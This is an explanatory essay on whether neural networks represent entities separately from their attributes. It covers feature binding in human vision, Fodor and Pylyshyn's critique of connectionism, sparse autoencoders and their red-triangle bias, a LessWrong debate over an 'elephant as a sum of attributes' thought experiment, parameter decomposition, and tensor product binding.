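# Whether neural networks represent entities separately from their attributes

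## What it means to represent a thing apart from its properties

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. One question for researchers is whether these lists represent a thing separately from its properties. Given the phrase "a tiny pink elephant", a network may compute one signal for the elephant and others for its size and colour, so that the elephant signal would stay the same if the animal were huge and grey. Or it may compute only a bundle of properties (tiny, pink, trunk, big ears), with no separate signal for the elephant itself.

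An *entity* is anything that can have properties. It can be a kind such as elephant, a named individual such as Paris, or an object in the current input, such as the second square in a picture. An *attribute* is a property an entity can have. An *identity signal* is any part of the network's numbers that identifies an entity regardless of its attributes.

The elephant phrase raises the question of whether a network has an identity signal for the kind *elephant* or represents it only through the typical properties of elephants. Some people think the phrase alone nearly settles this, since elephants are normally neither tiny nor pink.

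For entities that a language model learned about in training, a different question is whether the model represents the entity itself or only stores facts about it. A model learns thousands of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France and lies on the Seine. If the French government moved to Lyon, Paris would lose an attribute but would still be Paris. A model that represents the city itself would have something besides the stored facts that stays the same after this change.

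A network could encode both colours and both shapes in "a red square and a blue circle" perfectly and still fail to distinguish it from "a blue square and a red circle", which contains the same colours and shapes. Recording which attribute belongs to which entity is called *binding*. A representation that lists the properties present without pairing them is a *bag of concepts*.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A network might have an excellent signal for elephants and still swap the colours when a pink elephant stands next to a grey mouse. It might also correctly match each colour to its noun in "the dax is red and the wug is blue", even though both nouns are invented and training could not have supplied a label for either.

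### Where the questions come from

Philosophers have long debated whether an object is anything more than its properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the bundle theory, on which an object consists of its properties, and a rival view on which it also contains a "bare particular" that bears the properties and makes exact duplicates distinct from each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substance* gives the example of an elephant, whose "substratum" is what remains after you set aside its shape, size, colour and other properties. Neither view determines how a network must work, since a network could keep a label for elephants even if elephants are bundles of properties.

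Experiments on binding began with the study of vision. If one part of the visual system registers red and green while another registers an X and an O, a person still needs some way to tell that the X is the red one. The psychologist Anne Treisman had worked on this problem since the late 1960s. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that people first register simple features automatically and across the whole visual field at once. They then attend to one location at a time, and attention acts as the "glue" that joins the features there into an object.

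Their first experiment asked six people to find a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, a target that neither colour nor shape alone picks out. Search time rose in a straight line with the number of letters on the card, at a rate that suggested about 60 milliseconds per letter scanned. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the time needed to find it.

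The theory also predicted that people who cannot attend properly should see the right features in the wrong combinations. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tested this in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. Treisman (2014) recalled that when she tried the task herself, she announced that she could see the letters clearly and that they needed another theory, but her assistant then told her she had been swapping the colours. In the experiment, people reported two black digits and then whatever they had seen of the three coloured letters between them. On about a third of trials, they gave a letter the colour of one of its neighbours. Correcting for plain misperception reduced this to a quarter.

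A patient with damage to both parietal lobes showed the same failure even with several seconds to look. He had great difficulty saying which colour each of two letters was, yet he could report a lone red letter among green ones.

The search results have held up less well than the swaps. Other laboratories, using more vivid displays, found that people could sometimes find a combination of features as fast as a single feature, and Humphreys argues in *Feature confirmation in object perception* that the theory needs several forms of feature integration instead of one. But the swaps matter more for the question of binding, because they show that a system can identify every property correctly and still lose track of which properties belong together.

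With Daniel Kahneman and Brian Gibbs, Treisman later added the idea of an *object file*, a temporary record of one object in view that the visual system opens by place and time and updates as the object moves or changes. She compared it to the file police open on an incident before they know much about it. In one of the group's experiments, two letters appeared and then seemed to glide to new positions. People named one of them about 30 milliseconds faster if the same letter had been in the same moving object beforehand, with no such gain if it had been in the other object. The three psychologists distinguished these files from the permanent mental dictionary people use to recognise kinds of things. On their account, a person can follow something before identifying it, which is the difference in human vision between binding and having a label for a kind. Researchers still dispute whether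 tracking needs a pointer with no properties at all. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* sets out an account that relies on a representation of the tracked object instead.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), turned the problem into a challenge to connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with artificial networks of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. Many connectionists held that a concept such as CUP is a pattern over smaller "microfeatures" such as *has-a-handle*. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a set of features has trouble representing who does what to whom. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally has the same features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. Adding a feature for every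 whole combination, such as being the one who loves Mary, would distinguish the two beliefs, but the number of basic features would then climb towards the number of sentences in the language.

Their second argument was from what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts contain the same parts in different positions, but not if *John-agent* and *John-patient* are two unrelated features.

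Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can produce structured thought by implementing a conventional symbol-processing machine, but they objected that the symbols would then explain that thought. They also distinguished the question of whether CUP is a basic item or a bundle of microfeatures from the question of whether a system can combine its items into structures. Either answer to the first question leaves the second open. They are more open to challenge in treating it as irrelevant whether one unit or a pattern of units carries a given content, because what a pattern of numbers can keep separate depends on the arithmetic of patterns.

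### How a network encodes a property

Modern networks process their input in layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector, called the *activation*, for each piece of the input, such as a word or part of a word in a text, or a small patch in an image. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and an activation often has several thousand. When a language model reads "a tiny pink elephant", the activation at "elephant" can also encode the elephant's size and colour, because the layers pass information from earlier words to later ones.

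A single number in an activation seldom means much on its own. The usual working assumption is that a network encodes a variable along a *feature direction*, a direction in the space of possible activations. A *linear readout* measures the variable by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers and pink lay along (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is strongly pink, while (4, −3) gives 0. Linear readouts are a sensible first guess at how networks work because the next layer starts with the same operation, a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. An identity signal for *elephant* could then be a direction whose reading stays the same when the readings for size and colour change.

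A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, though, and networks seem to encode far more variables than that. They can do this by letting directions overlap a little, which researchers call *superposition*, but the overlap causes interference between features. Suppose three features are represented by arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. When one feature is active, its own readout is 1 and the others are −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative readouts gets the right answer. When two are active, each of their readouts is only 0.5. The overlap can be much smaller in larger spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of around 1/64 in size. Even so, superposition works best when few features are active at once, and a scene with several objects activates many.

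### Reading activations and changing them

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to undo superposition by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The activation at "elephant" might be a large amount of one dictionary entry, smaller amounts of two others, and none of the many thousands that remain. Researchers then look at which inputs activate an entry and give it a name, perhaps "elephant" or "pink". The network doesn't use this name, and an entry named "elephant" may actually respond to trunks. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point about the labels on connectionist diagrams, which can all be changed without affecting how the machine runs.

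A *probe* is a small classifier, often a single linear readout, that researchers train to predict a variable from activations, such as whether the elephant in a sentence was pink or grey. If it does well on new sentences, the colour is decodable from the activations, but the network may not use it. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, the first for the animal and the second for the colour, and the final layer might multiply the second by zero. A probe would read the colour perfectly, yet the network's output would be the same for every colour. Real networks contain a lot of unused information like this, because much of the input survives for several layers whether or not anything depends on it.

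Probes can mislead in other ways too. If every elephant in the training examples is grey, a probe for elephants may have learned to detect grey. And a complex probe can compute the answer itself from information that the network never combined.

Finding out what a network uses requires changing something and observing the output. In *patching*, researchers run the network on two inputs, such as "a tiny pink elephant" and "a tiny grey elephant", then copy an activation from the second run into the first and let the first run continue. If the model now gives the colour as grey and the animal as an elephant, the copied activation carried the colour and the later layers relied on it. This is much better evidence than a probe can give, but it has limits. Copying a whole activation moves everything in it, so showing which part mattered requires a narrower swap, such as one along a single direction.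 A swap that changes nothing proves little if the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. Mixing two runs can also produce a state that no ordinary input would.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Editing a language model's activations provides evidence most directly about binding. If researchers swap the markers for two entity-attribute pairs, and the model then gives each entity the other's attribute, the model was using those markers. This doesn't show whether the model has a label specific to *elephant*, because a marker for "the first thing mentioned" would work equally well for an invented word.

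Studies of stored knowledge concern individual entities, such as Paris. If researchers could change one fact about Paris while the model still treated it as the same city and kept its other facts, that would be good evidence that the model represents the city separately from its properties. If the other facts change too, either the model uses a shared code for the city and its facts or the edit was imprecise, and it can be hard to tell which.

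Researchers often measure an image model's *embedding*, a single vector that summarises a whole picture. They can test whether the embedding differs between a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle, and whether a probe can recover which colour goes with which shape. Positive results are evidence that the pairing can be decoded from the embedding, but a system that matches pictures to captions may still not use this information.

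Researchers can also train a network on red squares, blue squares and blue circles, then test it on red circles. Success on such a *held-out combination* is called *compositional generalisation*, and it shows that the training data does not need to include every pairing. It is limited evidence about binding because, with only one object in the picture, no property can be assigned to the wrong object, and a bag of concepts containing "red" and "circle" gives the right answer.

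*Counterfactual images* show familiar things with an atypical attribute, such as a rabbit with four ears. They test whether a model's answer matches the picture or the usual facts about rabbits. If a model answers "two" when asked how many ears the rabbit has, it may have failed to detect the extra ears, or it may have encoded them but still given the usual number. The error does not show that the model lacks an identity signal for rabbits, because a strong signal closely tied to the typical facts could produce the same mistake.

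## Can an entity be just a sum of its attributes?

In or shortly before mid-April 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, who studies how neural networks compute their outputs, posted a thought experiment on the forum LessWrong. He described a language model in which every animal is only a weighted sum of attributes, but some parts of the model respond specifically to elephants. People disagreed in the replies about whether such a model represents elephants at all.

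Bushnaq was challenging a slightly different assumption, which researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually make: that an activation is the sum of all the features the model uses, each multiplied by its value. Many of them think this follows from the weaker assumption that every feature has a linear readout. In his example, every feature has a linear readout, but the activation does not equal that sum.

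### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

The imaginary model has 1,000 animal features, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot, each with its own direction. The features are *sparse*, meaning each is zero or negligible on most inputs. All 1,000 directions lie in a 50-dimensional part of the activation space. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length, *span* that part, so any vector in it is a weighted sum of them. The elephant direction is therefore a weighted sum of the attribute directions, with weights that fit elephants.

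The model's later layers contain many *circuits*, small pieces of computation that each do one job. Some retrieve facts about particular animals, and they read the animal directions. Others read an attribute direction. For example, one might infer that a furry animal in the room is bad for people with allergies, using only the furriness direction. The size direction also represents the size of houses and economies, so circuits unrelated to animals read it too.

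If an entity's direction is a sum of its attributes' directions, adding the entity and its attributes together counts the same activation twice. Suppose there are two attributes, size with direction (1, 0) and furriness with direction (0, 1), and mammoth is (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a mammoth, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads the mammoth direction gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, while circuits that read size and furriness get 0.8 and 0.6. If we write the activation as a sum of all three features with these values, mammoth contributes 1 × (0.8, 0.6), and size and furriness together contribute 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1), which is also (0.8, 0.6). The total is (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual activation.

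The full model has the same problem. If **a** is the activation, *cᵢ* and **f**ᵢ are the values and directions of the animals, and *c′ⱼ* and **f′**ⱼ are those of the attributes, then

Σ *cᵢ* **f**ᵢ = **a** and Σ *c′ⱼ* **f′**ⱼ = **a**, so Σ *cᵢ* **f**ᵢ + Σ *c′ⱼ* **f′**ⱼ = 2**a**.

No dictionary built from these 1,050 directions can have all 1,050 feature values as its coefficients. Halving every value makes the sum correct, but the coefficients are then 0.5 for mammoth, 0.4 for size and 0.3 for furriness, and no circuit reads any of those numbers. A diagram of the computation based on this dictionary would show the mammoth circuit getting half its input from the mammoth entry and half from the attributes, but the circuit actually makes one measurement along one direction.

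Researchers could keep only the animal features or only the attribute features. With only animals, the fact circuits look simple, but a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections, one to each animal. With only attributes, the size circuit looks simple, but every fact about cats appears to depend on fifty separate inputs. Bushnaq concluded that circuits in the same layer can use different sets of features, so no single set may suit them all. The arithmetic supports this conclusion but doesn't show that real models are built this way. His only argument that they are was that there seems to be little reason for circuits to share one set.

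### The missing label

A commenter who posts as chanind objected that the example contains no real elephant direction. If *elephant* is the sum of the attributes elephants usually have, then it includes being large and not being furry, and the model can't represent a tiny elephant or a furry one. chanind also objected that an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes would have the same vector, and argued that a model that represents animals properly needs a label direction for each animal, nearly at right angles to every other feature, to tell "a tiny furry pink elephant with no trunk" from a rabbit of the same description.

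Bushnaq replied to the first objection that the model can represent a tiny elephant as *elephant + tiny*, and that a circuit storing facts about tiny elephants can read along the sum of those two directions. He pointed out that the elephant direction is nearly at right angles to each single attribute. It is spread over fifty attributes, so its overlap with any one is about 1/√50, or 0.14, which is about as much as two unrelated animals overlap.

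Bushnaq accepted part of the second objection. In this model, one cannot specify an elephant without attaching attributes to it, or specify a rabbit and then set its attributes to arbitrary numerical values. The model can only add extra attributes, more or less as on or off. One side effect is that "cute rabbit" reads as slightly cuter than "cute" alone, at 1.14 instead of 1 if rabbits have the usual cuteness of 0.14. He didn't mind this, since associations in his own mind seemed to work the same way.

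He also distinguished *elephant + tiny* from an "exampledon", his name for a new animal that happens to look like a tiny elephant. An exampledon would have its own point in the fifty-dimensional space and its own stored facts.

### Adding attributes and overwriting them

Suppose the elephant direction has fifty entries, one for each attribute, and each is either +1/√50 or −1/√50 (about ±0.14). Its length is then 1, and an ordinary elephant has an elephant reading of 1. Suppose also that the entry for size is positive, because elephants are large.

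Adding "tiny" at full strength subtracts 1 from the size entry, which lowers the elephant reading by 1/√50, to 0.86. Each further attribute that conflicts with being an elephant lowers the reading by the same amount, so with *k* conflicting attributes it is 1 − *k*/√50.

The model could instead overwrite the size entry rather than add "tiny" to the sum. The entry would change from +0.14 to −0.14, the value that any small animal has in this scheme. Its contribution to the elephant reading would then change from +1/50 to −1/50, so *k* such changes would reduce the reading to 1 − 2*k*/50.

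| Contrary attributes (*k*) | Elephant reading after adding them at full strength | Elephant reading after overwriting them at natural strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 25 | −2.54 | 0.00 |

How low can the reading go before a circuit misses the elephant? That depends on what the other animals produce. If their entries had random signs, a typical one would give an elephant reading of around 0.14 in size, and the closest of the other 999 would reach about 0.45. A circuit that responds to any reading above 0.5 would then ignore every other animal and still catch an elephant with three added contrary attributes. It would miss one with four, which gives 0.43. A tiny pink elephant, with two, gets through at 0.72. (Real animals are less convenient than random ones. Two species that differed in only two of the fifty attributes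 would overlap by 0.92, and the circuit would confuse them.)

A model with no elephant label can therefore represent a tiny elephant, so chanind's first objection fails as stated. But adding "tiny" at full strength distorts the size, which the elephant reading doesn't show. The size entry becomes −0.86, compared with −0.14 for a mouse, so the model has encoded an elephant about six times as tiny as a mouse. A circuit that compares sizes will fail, although one that only checks whether something is small will work.

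Overwriting gives a sensible size and barely changes the elephant reading, but the resulting vector doesn't show where it came from. An elephant with its size entry overwritten has the same vector as an exampledon that differs from elephants only in size. That vector's overlap with the ordinary elephant is 0.96, so circuits that store facts about elephants would respond almost fully to exampledons, and vice versa.

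Overwriting enough entries erases the elephant from the vector. Suppose the rabbit vector differs from the elephant vector in 25 of the fifty entries, so that the elephant vector initially gives a rabbit reading of 0. Replacing 13 of those entries with the rabbit's values lowers the elephant reading to 0.48 and raises the rabbit reading to 0.52. Replacing all 25 makes the vector identical to the rabbit vector, so no readout, however complicated, can tell the two apart.

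That settles most of the argument. Chanind's second objection, about the elephant and the rabbit with identical attributes, concerns overwriting and is correct. Bushnaq's *elephant + tiny* example, which concerns adding, shows that a model without labels can handle a few unusual attributes, but it doesn't address the case where all the attributes are the same.

Bushnaq also replied that a random code has a similar limit. Suppose that animals and attributes all had random directions in the same fifty dimensions. Any two would still overlap by about 0.14, so in the worst case about √50, or seven, extra features could cancel the elephant reading. That is right, but the overlaps in a random code have random signs and partly cancel, so seven added attributes typically shift the reading by about √7/√50, or 0.37. In the attribute code, seven contrary attributes all lower the reading, by a total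 of 0.99. A sum of attributes therefore does worst on unusual elephants, where a random label of the same size would do better.

The limit also depends on using linear readouts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate: that a network embeds features linearly, and that a linear readout can recover them. If the decoder may be nonlinear, classical results on recovering sparse signals imply that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough for *k* active features out of *m*. For a fixed *m*, this grows much more slowly with *k* than the *k*² dimensions required in the worst case above. But no decoder, linear or not, could separate the elephant from the rabbit after complete overwriting.

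### Half attributes, half label

When a commenter sided with chanind, Bushnaq replied that the missing label was not essential to his example. He suggested instead placing the 1,000 animals in a 100-dimensional space, with 50 dimensions for attributes and 50 in which each animal has a random vector. He thought any dictionary would still make some circuits look messy.

The random half of the elephant vector identifies the animal separately from its attributes, which greatly weakens the case that the elephant is just a sum of attributes. If all fifty attributes were replaced with a rabbit's, the random half would still show that the animal was an elephant.

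It is less clear whether this preserves his original point, because the double counting can now be avoided. A dictionary made of the random half of each animal plus the fifty attribute directions reconstructs an ordinary elephant exactly, with a coefficient of 1 for elephant and the true value for every attribute. A problem with the circuits can remain. If a circuit reads along the whole elephant direction, and the two halves are equally long, half its input comes from the attributes and a diagram will show fifty small connections. Those connections don't appear if the circuit reads only the random half.

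Circuits may read the whole direction, because random overlaps between animals fall from about 0.14 in fifty dimensions to about 0.10 in a hundred. As long as elephants have their usual attributes, using those attributes as well gives a cleaner signal.

Chanind had similarly conjectured early in the exchange that a circuit meant to pick out elephants might actually pick out "elephant + grey", since no pink elephant came up in training to force it to drop the grey. Suppose the first number in an activation is an elephant label and the second is greyness, so a grey elephant is (1, 1), a grey mouse (0, 1) and a green parrot (0, 0). The circuit adds half of each number and responds if the total is above 0.75. It gets 1 for the grey elephant, 0.5 for the mouse and 0 for the parrot. It is right every time, so training has no errors to correct and does not change the weights. But a pink elephant,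 (1, 0), gives 0.5, the same as the mouse, so the circuit misses it.

So the model fails on a pink elephant even though it has a good elephant label. Held-out combinations test the conjecture well because the experimenter knows which pairings were missing from the network's training data.

### Learning something new about elephants

Adam Newgas, another commenter, agreed with chanind. If *elephant* is fully a sum of attributes, he wrote, the model "has no fundamental notion of an elephant". A circuit that stores the fact that elephants are afraid of mice then checks for "grey and big and mammal" and so on. Repeating this check all over a model is awkward, but Newgas thinks that is what happens.

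His test was to imagine that researchers train the model further, on which animals' names score well in Scrabble, and that the model squeezes this extra attribute into the activation space. The old circuit for fear of mice still reads only the old list of attributes, because the new training data contains nothing about animals' fears. Circuits that form during the new training read both the old list and the Scrabble score. The old and new circuits therefore read different directions, and a tool that labelled the first direction "elephant" has trouble describing the second. If the model had something left over after all the facts about elephants were removed, old and new circuits would both refer to that remainder, and in a clear sense they would be about the same thing.

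Bushnaq called this a good example of something to watch for, but denied that it counted against his model in particular. Further training can also shift an ordinary elephant label slightly, for example to reduce its overlap with newly learned features. Old circuits then read the old direction while new ones read the new direction. On rereading, he realised that Newgas was instead contrasting a meaningful change in the sum of attributes (the Scrabble score) with the meaningless drift of an ordinary label. He couldn't see why that should matter, since a good tool should report two related directions and measure the gap between them whether or not the gap means anything.

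A single new fact barely changes the elephant direction. If the model adds a fifty-first attribute of equal weight, the old and new directions overlap by √(50/51), or 0.99. After fifty new attributes they overlap by 0.71. Even then the old circuits work as before, since new entries don't disturb the old ones. Newgas's argument is stronger when facts are *revised*. If elephants everywhere turned pink and the model learned this by overwriting the old color, every old circuit that checks for grey would lose a little of its signal, and it would lose more with each later revision. With a separate label for elephants, the model could change its stored facts about them while the old circuits kept reading the same label.

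The claim that attributes are the only real units here also has a weakness. Reading a sum of fifty attributes takes no more computation than reading a random label in the same space, since either way the circuit computes one weighted sum of fifty numbers. Bushnaq also noted that one can always describe a network completely in terms of its individual neurons, but that this explains almost nothing. He is right that the elephant direction can be a real part of how such a model computes, but it does not follow that the direction identifies elephants regardless of their attributes, as an identity signal must.

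### The red triangle problem

In his thought experiment, researchers who trained a sparse autoencoder and looked for an entry named "elephant" would probably find one, but this would be very weak evidence about which kind of model they have.

The reason is a known bias in the tool, which chanind called the "red triangle" problem. Demian Till explained how it arises in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024). Researchers usually keep the number of active entries low by training the autoencoder with a penalty on the sum of their values. Suppose a model has separate features for red and for triangle, at right angles, each with a value of 1. If the autoencoder uses an entry for each, the values add up to 2. A single entry of length one that points midway between them rebuilds the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. If red triangles are common enough, the autoencoder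 can lower its penalty by devoting an entry to them, even though the model has no such feature. This may leave a rarer feature without an entry.

Till's own examples came from text. Researchers at Anthropic had trained autoencoders of different sizes. One with 512 entries had an entry for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and one with 16,384 had separate entries for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The researchers suggested that larger dictionaries might get closer to the model's true features. Till thought it more likely that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the topic, and that a larger dictionary has room for more combinations of them.

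A test with known features soon supported the worry. The March 2024 paper *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used artificial data containing paired features, analogous to a colour and a shape. The autoencoders learned combinations instead of the separate features.

For animals the incentive is much larger. Rebuilding an ordinary elephant from attributes takes fifty entries of 0.14 each, a total of about 7.1, while a single elephant entry can do it with an amount of 1. So even if a model had no elephant label, an autoencoder trained on it would still tend strongly to learn an elephant entry. Both sides would therefore predict finding such an entry in a real model.

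Bushnaq and others at the safety lab Apollo Research had made a more general argument in January 2025, in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. In their example, the objects are red and blue squares and circles, and a model's later layers read colour and shape independently. An autoencoder with four entries would assign one to each combination of colour and shape, because then only one entry is active at a time instead of two. Adjusting the penalty or searching more cleverly for the sparsest description would probably not help, since the features a model uses need not be the sparsest ones. Sparsity can also favour the separate features. When three colours and three shapes are active at once, the separate features need six entries and the pairs need nine.

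One reader replied that the distinction hardly matters. If a "red square" entry and a "red circle" entry together cover everything red, then adding up their effects gives the effect of red, and researchers still learn that the model represents redness. The Apollo side answered that the same defence works for individual neurons, which also contain all the right information, but divided into the wrong pieces. The reader has a point for most practical purposes, but the argument fails for the elephant question, which is whether *elephant* is one of the pieces or a combination of them.

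Later studies give more reason for caution about using an autoencoder to list what a model represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an autoencoder mixes correlated features when researchers allow too few or too many entries to be active at once. Its results imply that most autoencoders in use allow too few. Size, greyness and trunks are also correlated. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* adds that single entries often cover only part of a curved structure. In one example from a real model, one entry responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of what looks like a single temperature scale.

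Till proposed penalising entries that point in similar directions, so that "the in topology" and "the in algebra" couldn't both remain. In one reader's quick trial, this reduced accuracy only slightly. The penalty would have little effect on the elephant direction, though, because in Bushnaq's space that direction overlaps each attribute no more than two random directions overlap each other.

### Taking apart the weights instead

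If activations alone can't show which directions matter, another option is to look at the network's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are arranged in grids called matrices, and each layer multiplies its input by these matrices. Bushnaq suggested first breaking the weights into simple circuits, then seeing which directions the circuits take as input. In his example, this should reveal both the animals and the attributes.

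The method, called *parameter decomposition*, splits a weight matrix into pieces, each with one *read direction* and one *write direction*. Each piece takes the dot product of the activation with its read direction and outputs its write direction scaled by the result. In the mammoth example, one piece could read along (0.8, 0.6) and write a fact about the ice age, while another could read along the furriness direction, (0, 1), and write a warning about allergies. Given the activation (0.8, 0.6), the first piece's readout is 1 and the second's is 0.6, and both are correct. The method avoids the double counting because the pieces have to add up to the weight matrix, not to the activation.

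A matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs rules for choosing among them. The main rule is that each input should require as few pieces as possible, and that removing the others, in any combination, should leave the output nearly unchanged. If a matrix that stores one fact for each of the 1,000 animals is split by animal, an elephant needs one piece, and the other 999 contribute only small interference. If the same matrix is split by attribute, every animal needs all fifty pieces, so the rule favours splitting by animal. For a matrix that only reads furriness, the rule favours splitting by attribute. The method can therefore find entities in some matrices and attributes in others, a mixed answer that no dictionary of activations could give.

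The words "in any combination" rule out a solution that creates a separate piece for every training example and switches on only that piece, which would reproduce the outputs perfectly without explaining anything. But the rule can be too strict. Each of the 999 unused animal pieces adds a little interference, and keeping the worst possible subset of them could make the interference add up and change the output.

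The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. It and its immediate successor focused mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version to a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. An average word or word fragment needed 205 of them. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the activation-based methods they compared kept using more as more became available. This is good evidence against the kind of splitting that worried Till.

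The decomposition is still rough. With only the pieces the method marks as necessary, the model predicted about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. When an optimiser searched for harmful ways to weaken the supposedly unnecessary pieces, 20 steps of search changed the output moderately and 320 steps wrecked it. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness may be the wrong goal, partly because of the interference problem just described.

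They also showed that editing a piece can change the model's behaviour. One piece was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". When they replaced its write direction with the direction for the letter "o", the model began to predict surprised faces. They say they chose this edit because it looked easy, and a conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, trained selected pieces and got better results after narrowing the selection to a single piece that responded to mentions of German.

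None of this tests the elephant case. The detailed studies in the 2026 paper concern attention to the previous word, sentence boundaries, phrases like "there is" and "it is", gendered pronouns and closing brackets. The study of "there is" and "it is" comes closest to Bushnaq's example. One matrix contains a piece that responds to "it" and another that responds more broadly to words that tend to come before "is", including "it" and "there". So a model can have separate pieces in the same matrix for a particular item and for a class that the item belongs to. But "it" is a word, not an animal, and the two pieces largely overlap in what they do.

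The method may also struggle with the hardest cases, in which an entity and an attribute always appear together. According to a comment on the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, it would have trouble separating circuits that are always in use together. It should be able to separate a circuit for size from one for elephants, because other things, such as houses, also have sizes. A circuit for trunks might be inseparable from the elephant circuit if trunks and elephants appear only together in the training text.

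A direct test would take the pieces at one layer that read animal attributes and the pieces that read *elephant*, and measure how much of the elephant direction lies outside the span of the attribute directions. In Bushnaq's original space, none of it does. In the half-and-half version, the part outside the span is about 0.71 times as long as the full elephant vector. Researchers could then remove that part while the model processes "a tiny pink elephant" and see whether the model still treats the animal as an elephant.

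## What a vector code needs to keep objects apart and handle new combinations

The argument about elephants concerned one animal at a time. With two objects in view, a code that adds feature vectors together has a different problem. Suppose red, blue, square and circle each have a vector, and a scene is the sum of the vectors for everything in it. "A red square and a blue circle" is then

**red** + **square** + **blue** + **circle**,

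and "a blue square and a red circle" is

**blue** + **square** + **red** + **circle**.

These are the same four vectors in a different order, so they have the same sum. No readout of that sum can distinguish the two scenes, however complex the readout is or however many dimensions the vectors have. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, whose vectors would have the same sum as those for a capybara perched on a duck.

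This matters because networks sometimes come close to adding features. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both together, and further examples supported the result. They also added the pink ball's vector to the elephant's and subtracted a plain ball's. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the vector for a pink elephant (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). That figure alone is weak evidence, because grey and pink elephants probably have similar vectors anyway.

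If elephant + pink ball − ball equals pink elephant, then elephant + pink ball equals pink elephant + ball. Together, the two results therefore imply that a model that added exactly would give the same vector to a picture of an elephant with a pink ball and a picture of a pink elephant with a plain ball. Klindt and colleagues list this problem as an open question. Real models add only approximately, so the difference between their vector and the exact sum may still encode which object is pink.

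### Multiplying instead of adding

The best-known fix is the *tensor product*, which Smolensky (1990) set out in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes a structure as a set of *roles*, each with a *filler*. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" the object role. For coloured shapes, we can treat the shape as the role and the colour as its filler. To bind them, the code multiplies every number in the colour's vector by every number in the shape's vector and arranges the products in a grid. It then adds together the grids for all the pairs in the scene.

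Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The two scenes then give:

```
red square + blue circle         blue square + red circle

         square  circle                   square  circle
red         1       0            red         0       1
blue        0       1            blue        1       0
```

The grid on the left is the identity matrix, and the one on the right has its ones off the diagonal. Both have the same row and column totals, so both contain one red thing, one blue thing, one square and one circle. They differ only in the positions of the ones, which show which color goes with which shape.

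To find the colour of the square, a readout takes the dot product of each row with the vector for square, (1, 0). The left grid gives (1, 0), which is red, and the right grid gives (0, 1), which is blue. This operation is called *unbinding*, and it works even if the role vectors aren't at right angles. Smolensky explained in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that it is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If circle were (0.6, 0.8), a readout could still get the square's colour by using (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0), because (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with square and 0 with circle.

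Binding a filler of *n* numbers to a role of *m* numbers with a tensor product takes a grid of *n* × *m* numbers. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers would need nearly 17 million, and an activation of 4,096 numbers has room only for a 64 × 64 grid. Binding three things at once in that activation, such as kind, colour and size, would leave 16 numbers for each. Exact unbinding also requires role vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are roles. With more roles than that, the code degrades gradually as the pairs start to interfere with one another.

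In the small example, each entry in the grid is a feature for one combination, such as "red square". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that such a code needs far too many features. The tensor product needs fewer when each vector is spread over many numbers. Thousands of kinds can then share 64 dimensions with some overlap, and a new kind can combine with every colour once it has its own vector.

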